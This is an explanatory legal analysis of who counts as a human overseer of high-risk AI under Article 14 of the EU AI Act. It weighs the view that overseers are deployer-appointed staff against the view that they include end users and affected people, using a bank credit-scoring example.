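# Who Oversees High-Risk AI under Article 14 of the EU AI Act: Deployer Staff or End Users

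## What Article 14 requires and who the parties are

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to risk. It bans a short list of practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, and places few or no requirements on most other AI. Article 14 covers one of the high-risk requirements, human oversight. Providers, the organisations that put AI systems on the market, must design high-risk systems so that "natural persons" can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The term means human beings, regardless of their jobs, as opposed to companies or public bodies. Among other things, the overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly.

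The term "natural persons" in Article 14 has two possible readings. On the narrower reading, they are people appointed by the organisation using the system, typically its own staff. On the wider reading, they also include end users and the individuals about whom the system produces results. The choice between these readings determines whom a provider must design screens and explanations for, and who must be trained.

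Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring tool from a software company. The tool scores each loan application, and a loan officer reads the score and decides. An analyst at the bank monitors the tool from month to month for errors and odd patterns. The officer refuses one applicant. If only the officer and the analyst are overseers, the software company can write its explanations for trained staff who have the tool in front of them. If the applicant is an overseer too, the company must also make something that works for a person with no training and no access to the tool.

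A refused loan applicant wants to know what to do next, while a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease wants to know whether to trust the prediction, so their explanations need different designs. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample for each. The applicant's card, built from a German credit data set, advises her to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it, and warns that a new job or another dependant could change the result. The doctor's card plots how age contributes to the prediction among the 50 most similar patients, with a band that shows when the plot is misleading. The paper links the doctor's case to Article 13, which covers what providers must tell the organisations that use their systems, and the applicant's to Article 86, which gives some affected people a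 right to an explanation.

### Which systems are high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives two ways an AI system can become high-risk. The first is through product safety law. The system must be a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one, and the product must need assessment by an outside body before sale. The Commission's *AI Act* page gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The second is through a use listed in Annex III. The Commission's examples include software that sorts CVs, software that scores exams, and credit scoring that leads to someone being refused a loan.

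The bank's tool qualifies as high-risk through Annex III. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, point 5 of that annex covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, with an exception for fraud detection. The Commission explains in its *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* that classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system. The software company's own description of the tool therefore matters a great deal.

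A system with an Annex III use can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It must also meet one of four conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task or doing preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which includes automated evaluation of a person's economic situation. The software company therefore cannot rely on the loan officer making the final decision to argue that its tool is low-risk. The Commission took comments on draft classification guidelines until 23 June 2026. Gowling WLG, another law firm, points out that even final guidelines are not binding until the Court of Justice affirms them.

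### The five paragraphs of Article 14

Paragraph 1, as currently worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that natural persons can oversee them effectively throughout their use. A tool that gives the bank's staff a score but no way to question it would fail this requirement, however diligent they are. The paragraph does not specify who employs these "natural persons" or what position they hold, which leaves room for the wider reading. The Commission's short summary of the article, which has no legal force, also refers only to "humans".

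Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. This includes risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as proper use. A plausible example of such misuse is a bank branch judging mortgage applications with a score designed for small consumer loans. Oversight protects the applicant, whose right not to suffer discrimination is at stake. That doesn't make her an overseer, just as hospital patients are protected by hygiene rules that the staff carry out.

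Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures in proportion to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, and it assigns them only to the provider and the deployer, the organisation using the system. The provider may build measures into the system before sale, where technically feasible, such as a screen in the bank's tool that blocks a refusal until the officer has opened the reasons behind the score. The provider may also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second look at every score near the cut-off. The law allows either kind or both.

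Paragraph 4 is the most detailed. The system that a provider hands over to a deployer must allow the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned" to do five things, so far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, particularly where the system informs or recommends decisions that people then take;
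- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools and methods are available;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

In the bank, point (a) describes much of the analyst's work, while points (b), (c) and (d) fit the officer reading a score. Point (e) matters more for moving machinery than for credit scoring, where stopping the system only delays applications, and the words "appropriate and proportionate" allow for that difference. The people in paragraph 4 are a narrower group than the "natural persons" of paragraph 1, because someone must have assigned them oversight. Article 26, on the duties of deployers, makes the deployer responsible for assigning it.

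Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. One example is a camera system that picks a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two natural persons "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified it. Article 14 sets no other qualifications for people. The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

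Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that the two verifiers may come from one or more organisations and may include "the person operating or using the system", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Someone who uses the system can therefore also be one of the verifiers. But the user in that sentence is the guard or official at the screen, not the person whose face the camera captured.

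### Providers, deployers and affected persons

Under Article 3, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, for money or free of charge. A deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal non-professional activity. The software company is therefore a provider, and the bank is a deployer.

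In *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), the Italian lawyer Nicola Fabiano uses the words "under its authority" to separate deployers from "mere end-users". He says a deployer has the power to decide whether, when and how to use the system, and his examples include banks that use AI for credit decisions. By that test, a bank's loan officer is not a deployer, because the bank chose the tool and sets the rules for using it.

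One party can be both provider and deployer, as when a bank builds its own scoring tool and puts it into service under its own name. The definition of deployer also covers natural persons, so an independent credit broker who subscribes to a scoring tool for her own business is a deployer. If she works alone, she is probably also its only overseer.

The Act uses "operator" in two senses. Article 3(8) defines it as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor, so the bank and the software company are operators but the loan officer is not. In recital 73, "human operator" has its everyday meaning of the person who runs the machine.

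The applicant's role is harder to identify, because the Act does not define it. Article 2, shown with its 2026 changes in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes "affected persons that are located in the Union" among those to whom the Act applies. But none of the 68 numbered definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page is for "affected person" or "end user", and the two that legislators added in 2026 concern company size. Definition 56, on AI literacy, mentions affected persons, along with providers and deployers, and "their respective rights and obligations". Definition 58 covers a "subject", but only as someone who takes part in a real-world test.

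Article 3 does not define "affected person", so the term has to take its ordinary meaning of someone about whom the system produces a result, or who is subject to a decision based on it. The missing definition weakens any argument from terminology alone, because Article 3 does not establish whether affected persons are overseers.

### Three meanings of "end user"

"End user" has no legal definition, so it can refer to different people. It may mean a professional user, who works with the system's output as part of a job, like the loan officer or a doctor. It may mean a private user, who uses a system for personal purposes, such as someone who runs a credit-score app to see whether a bank would lend to her. It may also mean an affected person, like the refused applicant, who never uses the bank's tool.

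More than one of these meanings can apply to the same person. The woman with the app is both a private user and the person about whom the app produces a result. The word "user" is also ambiguous. Günther and colleagues use it for the refused loan applicant in one part of their paper and for the doctor in the next. The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act used it for what is now called the deployer, so in older commentary "the user" of a credit-scoring tool may well be the bank.

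An employed professional user acts under the authority of the deployer, which can instruct her, train her and give her the power to overrule a score. The definition of deployer excludes private users. Article 2(10) also exempts individuals from deployers' obligations in purely personal activity, but the provider's obligations still apply. An affected person usually has no control over the system but has rights against the organisations that control it.

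### When Article 14 starts to apply

No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk requirements were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including the bank's credit-scoring tool, and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates. Until those dates, no authority can enforce Article 14 against a provider, and no ruling under the applicable rules has settled the dispute over who the overseers are.

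A system already on the market must meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, and selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. If the software company sells its first copy before December 2027 and does not significantly change the design, it can keep selling the tool to other banks without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

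The 2026 regulation left the text of Article 14 unchanged but altered where it applies. Its amendments to the high-risk requirements cover Articles 11 and 17 but none of the articles between them. Machinery with AI safety components now comes under the EU's machinery law, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to that law by 2 August 2028. For other Annex I products, the Commission may limit specific requirements, including Article 14, where sectoral law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and, under the 2026 regulation, Article 26, so the guidelines will have to cover both the design of oversight and the deployer's part in it.

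## The case that overseers are people the deployer appoints

On the usual reading of Article 14, overseers are people the deployer appoints to oversee the system. In the bank, that could mean the loan officer, the analyst or both. This reading includes many professional users, who are end users in one sense of the term, but excludes the refused applicant, who is an affected person. It fits private users badly, because they have no deployer above them to appoint anyone.

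Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) base their whole analysis in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* on this reading. The provider is responsible for the system's design and the deployer for organising the oversight. When overseers rely too much on a machine, Laux and Ruschemeier place the problem "at the level of the deployer", because the deployer appointed them. They call the overseers "human oversight agents" and distinguish them from "the subjects of the AI-driven decision", whose rights an overseer's mistake may violate. In their terms, a loan officer is an agent and the applicant is a subject.

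Melanie Fink, who teaches European law at Leiden, wrote the chapter on Article 14 in a commentary on the Act that Hart published in May 2026. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), she ties the requirement of "effective" oversight to the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. An organisation gives authority and a working environment to the people who work for it. Fink's research concerns public authorities, and the humans in her examples are an engineer at the training stage, a civil servant reviewing individual outputs and someone who can press stop. She thinks people are poor at double-checking an algorithm's accuracy but can provide the "ear" to which affected individuals are entitled, which makes the applicant the person the overseer listens to. This supports the usual reading, that the deployer appoints the overseers, only by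 implication, since Fink's criteria describe what an overseer needs and could in principle apply to anybody.

### Who does the assigning

The argument from wording starts with paragraph 4 of Article 14, which requires that when a provider supplies a system to a deployer, the people "to whom human oversight is assigned" can do the five things it lists. Paragraph 4 does not specify who assigns oversight. Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* page does, requiring deployers to assign it to natural persons with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The English text uses the verb "assign" in both articles, and neither article gives anyone else the task of assigning oversight.

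A bank can provide all of this to a loan officer by testing her competence, training her on the tool, authorising her to lend against a low score, and giving her enough time and an analyst to call. It could also train a loan applicant, at some expense. But it could hardly give the applicant the relevant authority, which is the power to set aside the score in the bank's own decision, because she would then be deciding her own application.

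Under Article 26(3), the deployer remains free to organise "its own resources and activities" to carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. A bank's resources include its employees and perhaps its contractors, but not its customers.

Article 26 treats affected people differently from overseers. A deployer whose Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to its use, and employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. If the applicant were already an overseer, the provider would have had to enable her to understand the tool's capacities and limitations, so a separate duty to tell her that the bank uses it would add very little.

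Other articles support this reading. Under Article 13(3)(d), as it stands in the 2024 French text from the Council of the EU, the instructions for use must describe the Article 14 oversight measures, including technical measures that help *deployers* interpret the output. Article 27 requires some deployers, including those that use credit-scoring systems, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. A bank using such a system must describe the groups of people likely to be affected, its oversight measures and its complaint procedures under separate points. The drafters evidently did not consider affected people part of the oversight.

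Article 9, on risk management, also requires the provider to consider the technical knowledge, experience, education and training it can expect of the deployer. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, criticise this duty as easy to satisfy, since a reasonable guess seems to be enough and the provider need not investigate. The duty still concerns the deployer's knowledge, so a software company that designed its screens for bank staff would meet it without considering what a member of the public can understand.

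None of these provisions is conclusive alone. Article 13, for example, mentions only deployers, but it governs a manual that only deployers receive. The provisions are stronger evidence together because they all fit one arrangement, in which the provider equips the deployer and the deployer equips the overseer.

### Recital 73 in three languages

Recitals help explain an EU law but are not binding. Recital 73 refers to a system that responds to the "human operator" and to overseers who have the competence, training and authority for their role. Article 26(2) requires the same three qualifications, as does Article 14(5) for the two people who must verify a biometric match.

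All official language versions of an EU law have equal force, so lawyers often compare them when one is unclear. The English text of the AI Act uses "operator" in two senses. The German text from the Council of the EU has a separate word for each role. The deployer is the *Betreiber*, the ordinary term for whoever runs a plant or business. An operator in the supply-chain sense is an *Akteur*. The human operator of recital 73 is a *Bediener*, a person who works a machine, which fits a loan officer at a screen much better than a bank or a borrower. The French text is no clearer than the English, because it uses *opérateur* for the companies and *opérateur humain* for the person.

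The language versions agree that someone assigns oversight to the overseers. The German recital refers to people to whom oversight has been transferred (*übertragen*), and the French recital to people to whom it has been entrusted (*confié*). Article 26(2) uses the same French verb for deployers, who "confient" oversight to natural persons, so the recital is as closely linked to the deployer's duty as in English. The French wording of Article 14(4) is a little looser, referring to natural persons "chargées d'effectuer un contrôle humain" (charged with carrying out human oversight). But nothing in the Act charges loan applicants with overseeing credit scores, so the argument that circumstance or the law itself could charge a person with the task is weak.

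Recital 91 is more specific than recital 73. In its German version, deployers should make sure that the people to whom they have assigned "die Umsetzung der Betriebsanleitungen und die menschliche Aufsicht" (implementing the instructions for use and human oversight) are competent. Under the recital, following the manual and overseeing the system are thus jobs for people the deployer has chosen, and the applicant never receives the manual.

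Comparing the French and German versions with the English provides limited independent evidence, because legislators negotiated the Act largely in English. Matching wording mostly shows that the translators understood "assigned" as most lawyers do.

### What an overseer must be able to do

A different argument starts from the purpose of oversight. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take that purpose to be reducing risk, as Article 14(2) does. They argue that an overseer can do this effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

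Causal power means the power to change the relevant part of the system or its effects. For an AI tool that assesses university applications, Sterz and colleagues think it may be enough that the overseer can disregard or overwrite the recommendation and then report problems to the provider. Someone who can only observe doesn't qualify, and neither does someone with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. The loan officer has causal power if the bank honours her overrides. If a manager reverses every override, she has only a pseudo-option and is an overseer in name only. The applicant can correct her data or complain, but this changes the outcome only if someone at the bank acts on it. She can also go to another lender, but that leaves the tool's result unchanged.

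Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to make a decision. The overseer must know roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. Laux and Ruschemeier use a hiring example from work by Langer, Baum and Schlicker to show why this is hard for an affected person. A provider states that its tool should select candidates from every group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women for interview. The women's rate of 0.30 is 75% of the men's rate of 0.40, which is below the provider's threshold. An overseer who sees all twenty outcomes has a warning sign to investigate, though whether the process was actually unfair is a further judgement. A rejected woman sees only her own outcome, which may have been correct.

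A refused borrower is in the same position. Discrimination in lending is often visible only across many decisions, and she knows about one.

Yet the applicant may know something that the bank does not. If the tool scored her on last year's salary, she can spot the mistake at once, while the officer sees a plausible number. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) never mentions understanding the system's *input*, which they consider potentially as important as understanding its output. Because the applicant knows more about inputs that describe her own life, the bank has good reason to ask her and the officer has good reason to listen, but she still depends on the officer to act on the information.

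Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that no normal person could stay attentive. A tired loan officer at the end of a long queue might also fail this condition. The applicant probably has as much self-control as anyone else, but she cannot use it to oversee a tool she does not control.

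The last condition, fitting intentions, requires the overseer to want to reduce risks, with suitable regard for others' interests. The loan applicant has good reason to report an error that counts against her but little reason to report one in her favour, even if it would leave her with a debt she can't repay. Bank staff have interests of their own, and Sterz and colleagues discuss the conflict that arises when one person both takes the decisions and oversees the tool. But the bank can set its employees' duties and enforce them, which it can't do with applicants.

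The table applies the five abilities in Article 14(4) to both people.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | Loan officer | Refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system and monitor it | Has the instructions for use and sees many cases; the analyst sees the overall figures | Sees one result and no performance figures |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Decides with the score in view, so the risk is real | Takes no lending decision based on the score |
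| (c) Interpret the output | Has the score, the tool's explanation and training | Could follow a plain explanation if someone gave her one |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | Can lend against the score if the bank allows it | Can only ask the bank to think again |
| (e) Intervene or stop the system | Can stop using it for a case and raise the alarm | Has no access to it |

The applicant could have ability (c), at least for her own result. She could not exercise (a), (d) or (e) with a tool built and sold in the ordinary way, and (b) concerns a decision that she doesn't make. Sterz and colleagues treat (d) and (e) as reflecting causal power and self-control, and (a) and (c) as reflecting epistemic access. An applicant with only (c) would understand a result that she had no power to change, so she would be close to the mere observer they describe.

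Their account also implies that an effective overseer is morally responsible for reducing the risk, because they hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. If the applicant counted as an effective overseer, she would share responsibility for protecting herself from the bank's discrimination. That would be odd under a law meant to protect her, but possible, since on their account several people can share responsibility.

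The functional argument shows that applicants would make poor overseers of the system as a whole, but showing that the law excludes them also requires an argument from the wording. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is better at showing whether oversight is effective than whether something is oversight at all. The applicant's lack of power also depends partly on how companies design their tools. If a provider built a customer portal in which an objection froze the refusal until a second employee had reviewed it, the applicant would have real causal power over her own case. Article 14 is a rule about design, so it may require tools to give applicants this power even though today's tools don't.

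### How "user" became "deployer"

The drafting history explains some of the confusion about end users. The Commission's expert group wrote about the self-determination of users in its 2019 guidelines. The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, which came before the draft law, drew on the group's work but was less broad. It listed possible oversight measures, which Griesel and Matschak summarise. A human might have to validate an output before it takes effect, or review it afterwards with the power to revise it. Someone might monitor the system as it runs and switch it off. Designers might build in limits so that the system hands certain decisions to a person. An affected person might ask for the later review, but the reviewer has the power to revise the output.

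Article 14(3)(b) of the Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act referred to oversight measures for "the user" to implement. Article 3(4) of the proposal gave "user" the definition that the Act now gives "deployer", so "the user" meant the bank, though someone reading the phrase out of context would probably think of a person using an app.

The European Parliament changed the word "user" to "deployer". Griesel and Matschak say the change was meant to distinguish deployers more clearly from private internet users, and Sterz and colleagues say that Parliament "rightly" wanted to avoid confusion with the end user. But Parliament left "user" in Article 14(3)(b), and it was still there in the provisional agreement reached in the final negotiations. Griesel and Matschak, who finished their draft in April 2024, could not tell whether this was an editorial slip or a deliberate choice to address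 somebody else. They concluded that "user" ought to mean the deployer here and asked for a correction. The text now in force has "deployer" there, as the European Commission page shows, which removes a possible argument that Article 14 gave end users a task of their own.

The old vocabulary can mislead even specialists. Shortly after explaining that "user" had meant the deployer, Griesel and Matschak write that the deployer must include tools that enable "the user" to oversee the system. By their own definitions, they should have written that the provider must include tools that enable the deployer to oversee it. Anyone who takes "the user" here to mean a borrower or a patient will wrongly read the passage as support for the wider reading.

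Two other changes bear more directly on who the overseers are. One replaced "individuals" in the Commission's version of paragraph 4 with "natural persons". Griesel and Matschak found the earlier German wording, *Personen*, ambiguous, because a "user" could be a company and *Personen* can include legal persons. The new wording made it clear that only human beings can exercise oversight. On this account, the change was meant to exclude companies, not to widen the group from staff to the public.

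The second change made the requirement for overseers' qualifications binding. In the Commission's proposal, the requirement of competence, training and authority appeared only in recital 48, which was not binding. According to Sterz and colleagues, the Council and the Parliament each moved it into Article 29 of their own versions, and it became Article 26(2) of the final Act. Both legislators, then, wanted a binding rule that ties the overseer to the deployer.

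Parliament had proposed a broader duty, under which deployers with control over a system would have had to implement human oversight in accordance with Article 14 and ensure that the overseers were properly qualified and had the necessary resources. The negotiators dropped this version in favour of the shorter duty, but the final text of Article 26(2) still has the deployer choose the overseers, and none of the changes gave affected people an oversight role. A defender of the wider reading might see the negotiators' choice as a refusal to tie Article 14 to the deployer. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the final wording of Article 14 did not adopt proposals to shift much of the oversight towards users and deployers, but their point concerns who bears the legal duty under that article, which is the provider.

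### The missing word in paragraph 1

The usual reading is weakest at Article 14(1), which calls the overseers "natural persons" without the word "assigned" that appears elsewhere in the article. Lawyers normally presume that a difference in wording within one article is deliberate. In Article 26(11), "natural persons" refers to people about whom the system helps to make decisions, such as loan applicants, rather than to staff. Taken alone, Article 14(1) could include such people among the overseers.

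The best answer is in the opening words of paragraph 4, "For the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3". Paragraph 4 sets out how a provider puts paragraph 1 into practice, and it refers to the people assigned to oversee a system supplied to a deployer. Recital 73 likewise moves from a general term to a specific one. It begins with natural persons who can oversee the system, and then, "à cette fin" in the French text ("to that end"), turns to measures for the people entrusted with oversight.

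That answer is strong but incomplete, because a provider might do everything in paragraph 4 and still owe something further under paragraph 1. But it is hard to say what the provider would owe, and to whom. If "natural persons" in paragraph 1 means more than the assigned overseers, the paragraph has no test for who else is included. The group might include the applicant, her guarantor, her husband and a journalist interested in the bank. Each would need to be able to oversee the tool *effectively*, which in practice means having some power over it. Paragraph 4 limits the group, and a court that wanted a workable rule would have good reason to adopt that limit.

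Overseers can be limited to people the deployer appoints only if there is a deployer. The private user of a credit-score app has none, so Article 26(2) does not require anyone to appoint an overseer for her. If the app is high-risk, Article 14(1) still binds its provider. The only natural persons who could then oversee the app while it is in use would be the user herself or the provider's staff, if anyone could.

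## The case for including end users and affected people

No commentator appears to have argued outright that Article 14 makes affected people, such as a refused loan applicant, into overseers, so the case for that reading has to draw on other material. The open wording of Article 14(1), read with the ethics guidelines behind it, supports an argument that the law already includes them. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), who develop methods for describing why a model produced an output, often write as if the Act required that "users" or "humans" in general be able to understand these systems. There is also a case that the law should give affected people a share in oversight because they know things that staff don't. These positions are independent of one another, and Article 14(4) is a much bigger obstacle to some than to others.

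### Oversight and autonomy in the 2019 guidelines

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published the non-binding *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. One of their seven requirements is "human agency and oversight". According to the Commission's summary, this means AI systems should empower people and let them make informed decisions, and there should also be proper oversight mechanisms. A person might take part in each decision (human-in-the-loop), watch the system and step in when necessary (human-on-the-loop), or keep overall control of whether and how to use it (human-in-command).

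The argument for the wider reading starts from user autonomy, which is central to the guidelines' account of human agency. If oversight exists to stop AI from undermining people's autonomy, the people whose autonomy is at stake seem the natural ones to exercise it. A credit score, for example, restricts the applicant's choices far more than the loan officer's, and the wording of Article 14(1) is open enough to include the applicant as an overseer. Recital 27 of the Act also refers to the guidelines and mentions personal autonomy in its description of human agency and oversight.

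*Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) derives a general requirement of human oversight from both texts, quoting the guidelines' demand that the division of work between humans and AI "leave meaningful opportunity for human choice" and the open wording of Article 14(1). But the overseers it describes are "human moderators" who contribute domain expertise and help to identify unusual cases, a description that fits the loan officer or the analyst, not the applicant.

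Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) report in *Better together?* that specialist writers often assume human oversight is meant to preserve autonomy, in the sense of self-determination. The 2019 guidelines and the Commission's 2020 White Paper also link oversight to autonomy. The researchers point out that the Act does not explicitly state this aim. Article 14(2) instead names risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

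This omission weakens the autonomy argument, though perhaps less than it seems to. Fundamental rights in EU law include human dignity and the protection of personal data, both closely related to self-determination, so a defender of the wider reading could argue that Article 14(2) covers autonomy after all. But that would only add autonomy to the interests that oversight should protect, and the loan officer would still be the one to ask whether the score had left the applicant any real choice.

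The guidelines don't put the user in charge of oversight either. They say that deployers should make sure the systems they use meet the requirements, while end users and the wider public should know about the requirements and be able to request that others uphold them, including the requirement for oversight. The guidelines use "end users" to mean people who engage with a system directly or indirectly, which is broad enough to cover a private user and arguably the applicant.

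Data protection law, which the Leuven researchers also discuss, has a similar structure. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to certain fully automated decisions has a right to "obtain human intervention" from someone else. European data protection authorities interpreted this to mean that the person intervening should have the authority and competence to change the decision. The GDPR therefore connects an individual's self-determination with human control of a machine by giving the individual a right against the organisation and giving control to someone inside it.

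Corrêa and colleagues directly address who the overseers are under the Act, and name the provider, the deployer and the "appointed overseers", whom the deployer chooses. This list uses "overseer" loosely, since most providers and deployers are companies, not natural persons. Including them makes the list wider than the usual reading, but it still leaves out the public. Corrêa and colleagues do not list affected people as overseers, despite their keen interest in autonomy and fairness.

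Article 14(4) leaves the interpretive claim very little room. Point (d), the ability to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, guarantees autonomy to an independent credit broker who has assigned oversight to herself. It doesn't do the same for a credit applicant, who isn't using the bank's tool and so has nothing to decline to use. Autonomy can help explain what an overseer should care about, but the interpretive argument doesn't show how it could make someone an overseer when nobody has assigned her oversight.

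### "Users" and "humans" in XAI research

XAI researchers are interested in Articles 13 and 14 for a different reason. Both articles concern people's ability to interpret an AI system's output, which XAI methods are supposed to help with. Much of the field's writing refers to those people in very general terms.

*Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) is careful about the law in other respects, but its account of Article 14(4) omits the condition that someone has assigned oversight to the people concerned. The paper argues that lawmakers treat transparency as a means to ends such as accountability and human rights, while XAI researchers tend to treat it as a technical property worth having for itself. Working from the Commission's 2021 proposal, it describes Article 14(4) as requiring measures that enable "people" to understand a system's capacities and limitations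 and to interpret its output correctly. Later it refers to the understanding that "human users" must have. Article 13 of the proposal also required that "users" be able to interpret a system's output, but the drafters used that word to mean deployers.

Elsewhere in the paper, Gyevnar and colleagues discuss "AI novices", end users who know next to nothing about how a system works. They call this group the most important one for explanations and connect its worries about bias, privacy and trust with the issues the Act addresses. They never conclude that Article 14 entitles the refused applicant to an explanation she can follow, though a reader could easily infer this from these passages. Some of what they write goes against that inference. They mention "affected third parties" separately from users, and they worry that explanations may do such people little good because the law does not give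 them the tools to act on what they learn. An overseer under Article 14(4) must have such tools, so if affected parties lack them, the article does not make them overseers.

They also call the level of understanding in the proposal "lofty" and doubt that anyone could fully understand the limitations of a black-box model, whose inner workings are hard to follow. The article now has a more modest requirement, that overseers "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". Even this is difficult for a bank's analyst, and it would be impossible to meet if it applied to every applicant.

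Other work makes similar substitutions, and the people behind the word "user" turn out to vary:

- Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues (2024), in *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology*, write that high-risk systems must support "users" in understanding the system, staying aware of biases and interpreting its output. This is nearly the list in Article 14(4), with "users" in place of the assigned overseers. Their concern is with tasks that human operators used to do alone, and with how much control such a person can give up before she can no longer take responsibility. They are thinking of professional users, like the loan officer.
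- *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) places the ability to interpret output in Article 14(1) and gives it to "the individuals". The ability actually comes from paragraph 4, where only assigned overseers have it. But the passage goes on to discuss how much training "human overseers" have received, so this looks like a slip in citation more than a claim about the public.
- Calvano, Curci and colleagues (2025), in *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to including affected people. They reviewed 58 papers, selected from 762 search results, to find principles for AI that works in close collaboration with people. Their "users" may suffer unfair treatment by a model, which in lending would be the applicant's problem. They also write that people interacting with AI should have a right to explanations while being able to oversee its processes, which joins an affected person's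 right to an overseer's ability in one sentence.

Only the last of these supports the wider reading, and only weakly. The review is meant to guide designers, and it does not address whether the people who receive explanations are the same people who oversee the system. Other research in the field is worded more precisely. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues, 2021), which worked from the same 2021 proposal, reads Article 14(4)(c) as enabling "the individual supervising the AI system" to interpret its output, so that they can decide whether to disregard it. The survey mentions affected persons separately, in saying that a good measure of explainability should show whether an explanation lets somebody assess the risks to those persons' rights.

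*Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), written by specialists in human oversight, points out that the person operating a system may be a user without being part of its oversight personnel. A bank clerk who types in applications and passes on the scores, for example, would be a professional user but not an overseer.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of human oversight. Twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields wrote it after a 2025 seminar on the subject. One of them, Tim Schrills, had also worked on the 2024 paper that refers to "users". In the 2026 framework, human oversight "requires explicit assignment", as well as training and a place in an organisation. The framework has two layers. The task layer contains the AI system, its task, and the people who use it or are affected by it. The oversight layer contains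 the people who monitor the task layer and intervene in it. A refused applicant belongs in the task layer, which the overseers monitor.

The same person can have a role in both layers, though. The framework's example is a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool, overrides its wrong results and reports the pattern to others. The framework also allows an affected person to hold an oversight role, but not on the grounds that the system affects her.

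The use of "user" in XAI papers is therefore consistent with Article 14(4) when the word means a professional user assigned to oversight, as it roughly does in much of this literature. It misdescribes the article when it covers novices or affected people.

### Giving affected people a part in oversight

The claim about what oversight *should* be is in better shape, because it need not show that the law already agrees.

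The best premise for including end users and affected people is that they know relevant facts a system may not register. Corrêa and colleagues argue that human oversight can make decisions fairer partly because people can take account of such circumstances. They imagine a teacher whose student keeps failing. A system that assessed the student on marks alone would record poor performance. The teacher talks to the student and learns of an undiagnosed condition, or of younger siblings who need care at home, and can then extend a deadline or change the form of the assessment. The example is about the teacher's empathy, but it depends just as much on what the student tells her, because without the conversation she would have the same marks as the system.

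Corrêa and colleagues find a similar lack of knowledge among providers. The provider decides most of the oversight measures, yet it may know little about where and on whom a deployer will use the system, and the Act does not oblige the two to cooperate on designing the measures. Overseers also need to know about the groups of people and the places involved in order to notice discrimination. Corrêa and colleagues do not recommend consulting the people concerned, though it would be a short step from these findings. They recommend that providers and deployers talk to each other before first use, that providers build flexible interfaces, and that overseers get enough time and training in the psychology of working with machines.

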